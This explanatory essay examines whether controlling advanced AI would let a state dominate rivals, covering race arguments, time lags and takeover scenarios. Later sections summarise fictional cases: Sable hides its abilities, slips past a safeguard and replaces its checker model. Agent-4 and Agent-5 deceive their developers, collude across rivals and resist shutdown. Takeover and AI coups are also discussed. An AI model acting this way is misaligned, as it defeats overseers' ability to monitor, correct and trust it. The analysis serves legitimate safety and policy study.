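# Would Controlling AI Mean Controlling the World? AI's Advantage over Unprepared Humanity and a Controller's Advantage over Rivals with AI

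## The claim that control of AI would bring control of the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and "superintelligence" to mean one far better than that. People have long debated whether such a system could take power from humanity. A newer debate, mostly among politicians, company heads and strategists, is about what a country would gain by building such a system before its rivals. Many people conclude from the older debate that if an AI could overpower humanity, whoever controls it could overpower everybody else.

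The idea has reached senior levels of US politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a story about a race with China has taken hold in the United States.

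### The inference and its missing premise

Laid out as an argument, the reasoning runs:

1. An advanced AI could overpower humanity.
2. Some person, firm or state could direct that AI.
3. So that person, firm or state could overpower everyone else.

Arguments for premise 1 usually start from what a very capable AI could do to people who have nothing like it. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on the forum LessWrong, says an AI could earn money anonymously (as the inventor of Bitcoin did), persuade people using detailed psychological models, break into devices, and copy itself to other computers. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's methods to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the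 assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Premise 2 adds a human who directs the AI. *AI takeover*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, lists an explicit instruction as one reason a superintelligence might attempt a takeover, and says someone will probably give such an instruction eventually.

The humans in premise 1 have no comparable AI, but the "everyone else" of the conclusion includes governments and companies that have been building their own. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which people seldom state, that the controller's opponents would be as defenceless as the humans in premise 1. That could be true either because the opponents had no such AI or because theirs lagged too far behind to affect the outcome, but premises 1 and 2 don't guarantee either condition.

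The aims differ too. An AI that wrecked civilisation would have overpowered humanity in a fairly plain sense, but a government wants to end up ahead of its rivals, with its own population alive and with losses it can accept. Mateusz points out in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation and still be unable to reliably shift the geopolitical order in one side's favour. It is therefore consistent to fear AI takeover and doubt that any country could use AI to dominate the rest. Mateusz also distinguishes the theoretical thesis that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world from the practical thesis that the United States could build such an AI under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. Arguments about AI takeover are relevant at most to the theoretical thesis.

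### The terms of the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A state that could disarm every other army and prevent any of them from rearming would have it. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what is sufficient depends on the circumstances, and a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Some writers also require the advantage to last. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), it includes the ability to sustain one's position indefinitely, so a country that could win any war this year but not next year would not have it.

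The *controller* is the person, group, firm or state whose instructions an advanced AI follows. In a fictional vignette in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, the controller is one man, the head of a US government project whose AI systems follow only his instructions. An *unprepared defender* has no AI comparable to the attacker's and no defences built with such AI, such as an army of 2020 facing a superintelligence. A *near-peer rival* has AI similar to the leader's but somewhat weaker, as a Chinese laboratory would if its best model trailed the best American one by half a year.

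A lead can be measured in time or in ability, and people often run the two together. The *time lag* is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. If the leader's AI can design a working missile interceptor in January and the follower's AI can do so in July, the lag is six months. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment: in April of that year, one side's AI can design the interceptor and the other's cannot. The speed of progress links them. If both sides move along the same path, the follower's AI today is as good as the leader's was one lag ago, so roughly

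capability gap ≈ time lag × rate of progress.

A six-month lag means little when six months bring small improvements. It means a great deal when they bring what used to take decades.

An *intelligence explosion* matters to this claim because it could widen the leader's advantage. It is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. For example, a system might take a year to design a better successor, which then designs its own successor in three months. While progress accelerates like this, a rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology to followers through copying, trade, leaks, espionage or independent discovery, can reduce the leader's advantage. A rival that stole the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) could erase months of lag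 overnight.

Better AI can lead to conquest only after someone turns it into weapons, industry or political control that rivals cannot resist. *Conversion time* is how long this takes. If an AI designs a drone fleet in a week and factories need two years to build it, the conversion time is about two years.

### Who relies on the inference

The best-known statement of the claim is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The series predicted AGI as soon as 2027, and Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that thesis. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could compress a century of military research into less than a decade. A lead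 of one to three years might then be worth as much as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the US-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition won that ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner extends the claim to opponents with nuclear weapons. He also argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

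The figure of one to three years fits Aschenbrenner's estimate of a century of progress in a decade. That is ten times the historical pace, so two or three years would bring 20 to 30 years' worth of progress. Three months would bring only two and a half years' worth, far short of the Iraqi case. To fit 25 years of military progress into three months, research would have to run about a hundred times faster than it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough before anyone deploys them widely, by shutting down opposing forces through hacking, threatening enemy leaders with limited drone swarms, or developing new bioweapons. The claim about months therefore assumes both a very large capability gap and very little time needed to turn it into military power.

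The argument also assumes that the opponent lacks superintelligence. Aschenbrenner writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and he describes "pre-superintelligence militaries" as hopelessly outclassed. On his account, a lead would be decisive if the leader could keep it, but he does not take that for granted. He expected China to be able to steal the key algorithms or the finished models unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon.

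A more careful statement of the case for racing comes from two of its critics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it from four assumptions:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Successfully controlling AGI, "while competitors do not", gives the controller a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who obtains that advantage.
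- Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Those who assume that AGI would give its controller a decisive advantage reason that AGI would automate most or all labour, that large numbers of AGI systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and that economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority.

The qualifying clause, "while competitors do not", makes that assumption much easier to accept, because competitors without AGI would be close to unprepared defenders. But it also limits the assumption to a monopoly on AGI, and building AGI first brings a monopoly only until a rival builds it too. The case for racing also supposes that a competitor is racing, so that competitor may not be far behind. The leader would have to secure its advantage before the rival catches up.

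The case for racing to build AI depends heavily on this claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view as a game between two countries. A country that races alone gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 2, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Once they allow that winning might not bring domination, they cut the 4 to a 3, and racing is no longer better than restraint against a rival that holds back. This cut changes the order of the payoffs, though they warn against reading much more than the order into the numbers.

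The inference also appears in work on misuse. *AI-enabled coups* describes AI takeover and a seizure of power by a few people as having "pretty similar threat models". It adds that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads on AI. In the discussion beneath the post, one participant reasoned that a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon after such a coup, but conceded that the argument fails if the race is very tight.

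Some advocates do argue that a leader in AI could overpower even rivals who have AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, after which the leader's advantage can only grow and even a small head start becomes insurmountable. Rivals who began almost level would end up, in practice, as unprepared defenders. The argument is coherent, but it depends on whether leads in AI would grow this way, and evidence that AI could overpower humanity doesn't show that they would.

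### Whether anyone would be in control

All of this assumes that the AI does what its controller wants. Many people who expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful deny this, and if they are right, there may be no controller. Amadori and colleagues call their position the extinction doctrine. It largely shares the dominance doctrine's expectations about the pace of AI development, but its adherents think humanity will lose control of the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the contest between the West and China a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* predicts of powerful AI, on the present course, that "we will lose control of it". Rendall and colleagues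 are less certain, but they point out that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself become the ruler of the international order.

Their objection also bears on the missing premise, because a controller most easily gains an overwhelming lead if AI improves very fast. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that very fast improvement also makes loss of control more likely, because methods for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a much stronger one and developers would have little time to devise new methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this that an intelligence explosion could open a huge gap between AI systems without giving any human group a decisive strategic advantage, since that advantage requires somebody to remain in control. A faster explosion therefore makes the missing premise more plausible but premise 2 less plausible.

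The rest of the discussion nevertheless assumes, for the sake of argument, that premise 2 is true and the AI always follows its controller's instructions. This assumption is generous, but it isolates the contest between the controller and its rivals.

Whether the leader in AI could overpower rivals that have their own AI depends on how large its lead is and how long it lasts. The capability gap must be large enough that a near-peer rival's own AI no longer protects it, and the leader must hold that gap long enough to gain power that no rival can undo. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and both sides need two years to turn a new generation of AI into weapons. The leader's weapons then arrive six months before the follower's, and by that time the follower has had two years to copy, sabotage or prepare. Whether six months of unmatched weapons would be enough depends on how much better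 they are than whatever the follower has built in the meantime.

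## Why an advantage depends on what the opponent has

An AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of 2026 might fail against armed forces equipped with a slightly older version of itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point by numbering the stages of AI progress, with the best current AI at level 1, its successor at level 2, and so on. There may be no level N at which an AI gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those at level N−1, though people who expect the winner of the race to take everything seem to assume there is one. The controller of a level 30 AI might be able to dominate a world that has only level 1, but not rivals at level 29. Its rivals might have to be as far back as level 15 before it could dominate them.

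The figures 30 and 15 are only illustrative. Nobody knows how many levels of lead would be enough, and it could be as few as two. Still, arguments that AI could take over usually compare something like level 30 with level 1, which doesn't show how level 30 would fare against level 29.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* draws the same contrast with a thought experiment. It suggests that even Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for expecting gradual progress, would probably predict a sudden victory for a self-improving AI that appeared abruptly in today's world. If the runners-up had almost equally capable systems, however, they could fight back somewhat effectively and would soon reach the level the AI had started from, though it would have moved further ahead by then.

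"Advantage is necessarily relative," as Katzke and Futerman put it, and they set out what it would take for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

- The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous. If it is gradual, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity.
- Other states must not step in and halt the project before it pays off.
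- The AI must be able to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would have to beat the other frontier AI systems of its time and every plausible coalition of militaries and AI systems, not just today's militaries. A leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to three of them together. They accept that a frontrunner could in principle pull away gradually, but think this unlikely because the losing states would see it coming and gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

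Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could easily get fifteen levels ahead. Catching up can be cheaper than pushing forward, since a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, and states with good intelligence services can probably steal the model itself. They report that observers generally rate AI companies at two or three on a five-point scale of security against theft. They don't consider these points conclusive, because better algorithms could open up large leads and AI could help companies secure their systems.

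The outcome of a war also depends on more than the quality of each side's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a country with level 30 AI and few factories could lose to a country with level 29 AI and many factories.

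### A rogue AI and a human controller compared

A rogue AI, one that acts against the wishes of the people who built it, would start a conflict from a very different position than a human controller. Some of the differences help the controller, but most do not.

| | Rogue AI | Human controller | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | People may not know it is hostile until it acts | Rivals already watch it as a possible enemy | Rogue AI |
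| Presence inside the victims' systems | May already be running in their companies, laboratories and armed forces | Usually has to break in | Rogue AI |
| Vulnerability to retaliation | Can keep copies in many places, but needs chips and electricity | Has cities, leaders and citizens to lose | Rogue AI |
| Need to keep a population alive | Only if its goals or its power supply require people | Needs its own people and an economy worth having | Rogue AI |
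| Territory, army and industry | Has none at first | A state has all three | Controller |
| Legal authority | Has none | A government can command soldiers, officials and taxes | Controller |

A controller could try to make up for its lack of surprise by working in secret. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a large project could stay hidden, since foreign governments can watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. A controller could also gain access to its rivals' systems by selling them AI with hidden instructions, though a wary rival would be unlikely to use an enemy's software in its military.

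The two attackers differ most in their exposure to retaliation. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, observes that countries generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to them. An AI with no biological parts might not face that risk. Rendall and colleagues note that it could also spread copies of itself through the internet like a computer virus, so destroying one data centre would not eliminate it. But an AI that relied on power stations run by humans would gain little by killing the operators, and Sotala points out that any destructive plan has to include the means to rebuild afterwards.

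The attacker's aims affect how capable its AI has to be. Sotala imagines an AI that cares mainly about calculating the digits of pi and might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. An AI built to maximise the happiness of people alive today would have to find less destructive methods, which might require more sophisticated abilities. A government is closer to the second case because it has its own population to protect, so it may need a much larger advantage over its opponents than a rogue AI would.

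The controller still has real advantages. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI releases deadly plagues, legally buys drone factories to build up its own infrastructure, and takes over facilities that people have abandoned. A government that already has factories does not need to do any of this. It can openly order weapons, test them on its own land, and put its best scientists and largest data centres to work. Legal authority is particularly helpful at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

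But a rival great power also has territory, an army, industry and a government that people obey, so the two items that favour the controller largely cancel out in the contest that matters most here. They would help a lot against a small country or the controller's own citizens. Against a near-peer rival, the controller has to rely mostly on its better AI, and the controller lacks several of the things that make a rogue AI frightening.

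### When a rival six months behind might as well be unprepared

The argument so far assumes that a rival slightly behind in time is only slightly behind in ability. If AI progress is fast enough, a lag of a few months could instead leave the rival about as helpless as an unprepared defender.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this could happen even without a sudden jump. The argument starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo judged that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. The historical premise is open to dispute, but the scaling is worth taking seriously. If AI ability on some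 measure doubles at a steady pace, and both sides follow the same path, then

gap = 2^(time lag / doubling time).

The exponent is the number of doublings that the leader has completed and the follower has not. For a follower six months behind, the leader's AI is:

- 1.4 times as good if doubling takes twelve months
- 2 times as good if it takes six months
- 64 times as good if it takes one month.

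The last figure depends heavily on the lag. With monthly doublings, a three-month lag gives only an 8-fold gap, while a one-year lag gives a 4,096-fold gap. In the example of level 30 against level 15, if each level is one doubling, AI would have to double about every twelve days for a six-month lead to equal fifteen levels.

That pace would be extraordinary, but some people expect an intelligence explosion to be that fast. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff in which capabilities double every month, then every week, then every day. The gap is 2 multiplied by itself once for every doubling that fits into the lag, so it widens as the doublings speed up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts this widening gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

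The formula assumes that the lag stays the same while progress speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained why he had come to see a similar assumption in the 2019 argument as a serious mistake. If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows but they remain three seconds apart. The formula describes this case, in which each side's progress comes from its own AI. But if 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks dramatically. The wind represents progress that both sides share, as they would if most discoveries were public.

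Faster progress widens the leader's gap only to the extent that the leader keeps the sources of its progress to itself. If the leader holds 100 secret ideas and each side gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If public discoveries raise the pace to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead. In the extreme case, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. When the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, a six-month lag falls to about two weeks, and the leader stays ahead by a factor of 1.4.

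Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion altogether. He thought it would probably still be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano's doubts were about smaller entities such as companies.

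The significance of a 64-fold lead also depends on what is being measured. Intelligence is hard to measure, so several recent models of self-improving AI track how efficiently AI uses computing power. Ord points out that these are really models of an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". On that measure, a 64-fold lead means the leader could run 64 times as many AI workers of the same quality on the same chips. Their output would probably grow by less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If research output rose with the square root of the number of workers, for example, 64 times the workers would do 8 times the research. Somebody would then have to test the results and build something with them. However, Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also be getting smarter.

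The size of a gap also depends on how it is measured. Suppose the follower's AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks and the leader's makes one in every 6,400. The leader is 64 times better by the average time between failures, one of the measures Ord discusses. By success rate, the gap is less than one percentage point, 99.98% against 99%. For a single task, the two systems are nearly interchangeable. For an operation of 1,000 steps that must all succeed, the leader's AI would succeed about 86% of the time and the follower's almost never. A ratio of 64 could therefore be trivial or overwhelming in a conflict, depending on the job.

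Ord also warns that even unlimited effective computing power might not produce an AI that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off on other tasks. It is harder to check how well an AI would govern an occupied country, or predict a frightened government's reaction to an ultimatum, than to check the factors of a number, so the leader's edge in war and politics could be much smaller than its edge in mathematics or code.

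### How long the lead must last

Even a large lead decides the contest only if it lasts long enough for the leader to exploit it and rivals cannot interfere in the meantime. The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of an AI far enough ahead to hack into a rival system. The leading AI still needs time to gain full control, during which the rival may find a way to resist.

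It matters when one takes the lead to end. A rival doesn't have to match everything the leader has built. As Wu notes, it only needs the means to counteract the attempt at domination, which usually takes less time to acquire than domination itself. If the rival begins work on a defence once its AI reaches the level the leader's had at the start, the leader succeeds only if

conversion time < time lag + time the rival needs to build a defence.

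Suppose the lag is six months, the leader needs two years to build a force nobody can resist, and the rival needs one year to build an adequate defence. The rival is ready after 18 months and the leader after 24, so the attempt fails. If the leader needs only nine months, it succeeds nine months before the rival is ready. But if the defence is a set of software patches that takes one month, the rival is ready after seven months, and the leader is too late even if it needs only nine. The rival could also be ready sooner by starting on its defences earlier with weaker AI.

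Faster progress makes the leader's AI much better than the follower's, but the follower still reaches any given level one lag later. The leader also needs better AI to shorten the conversion time. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment, but much less plausible for anything that requires mines, factories and trained crews. A plateau would also hurt the leader. Ord expects explosive growth to slow eventually as AI nears a limit in algorithms, hardware or training data. If both sides face the same limit, the follower reaches it one lag after the leader, and the gap largely disappears.

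Rivals may act before any of this happens. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country that races to superintelligence. Its rivals may be able to keep pace by stealing its research, and if they can't, they have more reason to use sabotage or force. The leader would need its rivals to remain unable to copy or stop the project until it is finished.

After that, the leader would have to keep others from catching up. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later" unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He worries that the latecomer's AI would kill everyone, but his doubt about stopping latecomers also applies to a controller trying to keep its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise criticises arguments for US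 leadership that assume a temporary advantage in speed will become a permanent strategic position.

The outcome need not be all or nothing. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the winner's advantage a value between 0 (no advantage) and 1 (winner takes all), which depends partly on how quickly winning turns into military advantage. A leader that misses its deadline could still end up richer, safer and better armed than its rivals, though it wouldn't rule them.

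### Whether near-peer AI would also protect humanity

If near-peer AI protects rival states from a controller, it should also protect humanity from a rogue AI. People who use this argument to dismiss the controller's prospects may therefore have to worry less about AI takeover too. Eric Drexler, whom Issawiki quotes, finds it extremely implausible that humanity would confront high-level AI before some group of people had AI that could be strategically decisive in their hands. If so, a rogue AI would rarely face unprepared defenders. This objection weakens the case for both kinds of takeover to some extent, but the protection might work better against a controller for several reasons.

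A rogue AI may be able to cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major" one, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. According to the EA Forum entry on decisive strategic advantage, domination may be much harder than destruction because it may require being safe from all existing and future attacks. Near-peer AI could therefore prevent any attacker from ruling the world but fail to prevent one from devastating it.

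The balance between attack and defence matters for the same reason. Defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop bad ones, partly because of this imbalance and partly because people might not trust the good ones enough to let them act. If attacking is easy, however, a controller's rivals can attack too, so the controller has to survive retaliation as well as win. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares a world with several AGI-holders to the nuclear standoff, in which nine countries have so far avoided destroying one another. The threat of retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, so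 it may not deter an AI that has none.

Rogue AIs may also be harder to deter. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Others might attack because they misjudge their strength. This could lead to many more attempts, though each would be no more likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts would be nearly 80%. A government with a 5% chance of conquering the world would probably not try at all, because it would also have a good chance of losing its capital.

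The biggest difference is whether the defenders could rely on their own AI. In a contest between states, the assumption that AI follows its controller's instructions applies to the rivals' systems too. If an AI has gone rogue, that assumption has failed at least once, and developers may have trained the defenders' systems by similar methods. Some of those systems might be copies of the rogue. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber and out-resource humanity if they coordinated against it. The near-peer argument therefore holds for humanity only if enough of the world's other AI systems keep following their controllers' instructions.

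A steep enough intelligence explosion would remove the protection that loyal AI systems give defenders in both cases. If a six-month lag makes a rival state's AI 64 times worse than the leader's, any defensive AI that is also six months behind would be 64 times worse too, whether or not the leader's AI still obeys anyone.

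## What AI takeover scenarios assume about the defenders

Arguments that AI could overpower humanity are often vague about the defenders. Written scenarios have to be more specific, because they have to explain why the defenders lose. Three of the best known are a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; and *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. The defenders in these scenarios have plenty of AI, but they lose mostly because the AI they rely on is secretly working against them. This is a different problem from facing a human controller whose AI is somewhat better than their own.

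### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's essay, on the blog Cold Takes, depends on an estimate of how many copies of a human-level AI its makers could run. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the computers used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is for a hypothetical system built around 2036.

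The essay then puts all the AIs on one side and all the humans on the other. It assumes that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky grants that one objection, that many companies and governments would have AI and would balance one another, is reasonable against many other horror stories. He thinks it fails here because AIs with a common interest in defeating humans could join forces, and then all that matters is how the AIs' combined strength compares with the humans'. People would get little useful warning, only scattered incidents too minor to make the world give up AI, until the AIs saw a chance of winning and acted together, as rebels do at the start of a civil war.

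If the AIs stay loyal to whoever runs them, the estimate is much less alarming for a near-peer rival. Several hundred million tireless workers would give the first controller an extraordinary advantage over an unprepared world, but a rival that finished a comparable training run six months later would have several hundred million of its own. The leader could use those six months to earn money and buy more computers, but the estimate gives no reason to think this head start would let it control the world. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs might be more dangerous in many ways than one full of them, partly because a hostile AI that copied itself would have little competition for servers.

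### A company against its own AI

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a fictional company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. AI in Context, which made a video retelling, quotes the book's version in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips and gets through as many words as a person would in about fourteen thousand years. Galvanic has half a dozen clever safeguards to stop its AIs from escaping and has tested them all on earlier models. During the run, Sable's thoughts drift into something like a different language, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm fails to do so.

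Sable also hides how capable it is. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book came out, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. When Galvanic makes a smaller version of the model, Sable breaks into the company's systems and replaces that version with one of its own design. Sable therefore also controls the weaker AI that people might have used to check on it.

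Sable has surprise and inside access, which a foreign government would usually lack. The failure of the safeguards is more relevant to a contest between states because it didn't depend on anyone's loyalty. A rival's defences could also fail against a new AI, even if they had worked against every earlier one.

### The part played by the weaker AI

*AI 2027* describes the defenders in much more detail and gives them a near-peer rival. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and its competitors start out 3–9 months behind. By August 2027 the main Chinese company, DeepCent, has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and is two months behind, with about 10% of the world's AI computing power compared with OpenBrain's 20%. The Chinese AIs speed up research tenfold and the American ones 25-fold.

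The scenario splits when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee votes to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is close behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

Chinese leaders see the danger from America early. They discuss moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI, and when DeepCent falls three months behind they offer large concessions in return for a pause. The White House refuses because it is winning. Meanwhile, Americans come to trust Agent-5. By 2028 only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, really understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. But DeepCent-2 has its own goals too, and instead of warning China it agrees with Agent-5 to help each other against the humans. Each AI persuades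 its own side to build factories and weapons, and then they arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the race ending, the takeover comes about two and a half years after Agent-5 arrives. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in late 2027, but it judges the risk too high because people could probably still switch it off, and they hold the nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical power. It could take over sooner, but it cares more about certainty than speed. Still, two and a half years is about ten times DeepCent's three-month lag. Had DeepCent-2 been loyal, China would have had an AI only three months behind the leader's, a correct understanding of the threat, and perhaps two years to prepare. The race ending does not show the leader beating such an opponent.

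In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold but its replacement only 20-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead. In November 2027 the US government effectively closes the next five American AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In December the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. By February 2028 the American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold.

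Some of OpenBrain's leaders are tempted by the idea that "he who controls the army of superintelligences, controls the world". The President chooses to aim for outright victory over China, and the United States achieves something close to this without a war. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American AI, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray it in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, a bloodless coup follows, and the world's countries join a federation under obvious American control.

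Of the three scenarios, this one comes closest to a human controller winning control of the world, and it depends on the rival's AI betraying the rival. If AI on both sides always followed its controller's instructions, as assumed here, DeepCent-2 would have stayed loyal to China, and the United States would have had to win using only its lead of 200 to 150.

### How far to trust a story

*AI 2027* acknowledges its limits, comparing guessing the strategy of an AI that surpasses the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its race ending follows what seemed most plausible to Kokotajlo and his coauthors. Its slowdown ending starts from the same point but follows what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. The American victory in the slowdown ending is therefore not a forecast that the leader of an AI race would win.

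A sequel shows how much the outcome depends on the starting assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down. (Kokotajlo concedes in the commentary that Agent-4's meek acceptance of shutdown was a flaw in the original.) One competitor's AI is loyal. Agent-4 escapes with the help of Chinese hackers and allies with the Chinese AI, but the two estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world together, so they bargain, and humans keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

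The comparison can't isolate the effect of the one-month gaps on this better result, because the writer also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. The writer tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and was unsure whether the return to a Consensus-1 treaty reflected something real or a lack of imagination. The treaty could also have collapsed into a world war, and the sequel follows the branch in which it holds largely because that branch was easier to model.

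Readers can check the early parts of a scenario against events. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, in comments that Second Thoughts published, said that AI had initially sped up software research much less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the starting point, while the leading companies' revenue had exceeded the forecast. Such checks help assess the scenario's timetable, but they don't show who would win a conflict in 2029.

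Writing a takeover scenario requires deciding who builds what and when. A good scenario can show that a route to takeover has no obvious contradiction, but not that the route is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is only about one in ten, though other scenarios might also end in takeover.

### The second-strongest AI

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a critique of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it in full and answered it passage by passage in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin set aside how soon such AI will arrive and objected that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest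 AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install some sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

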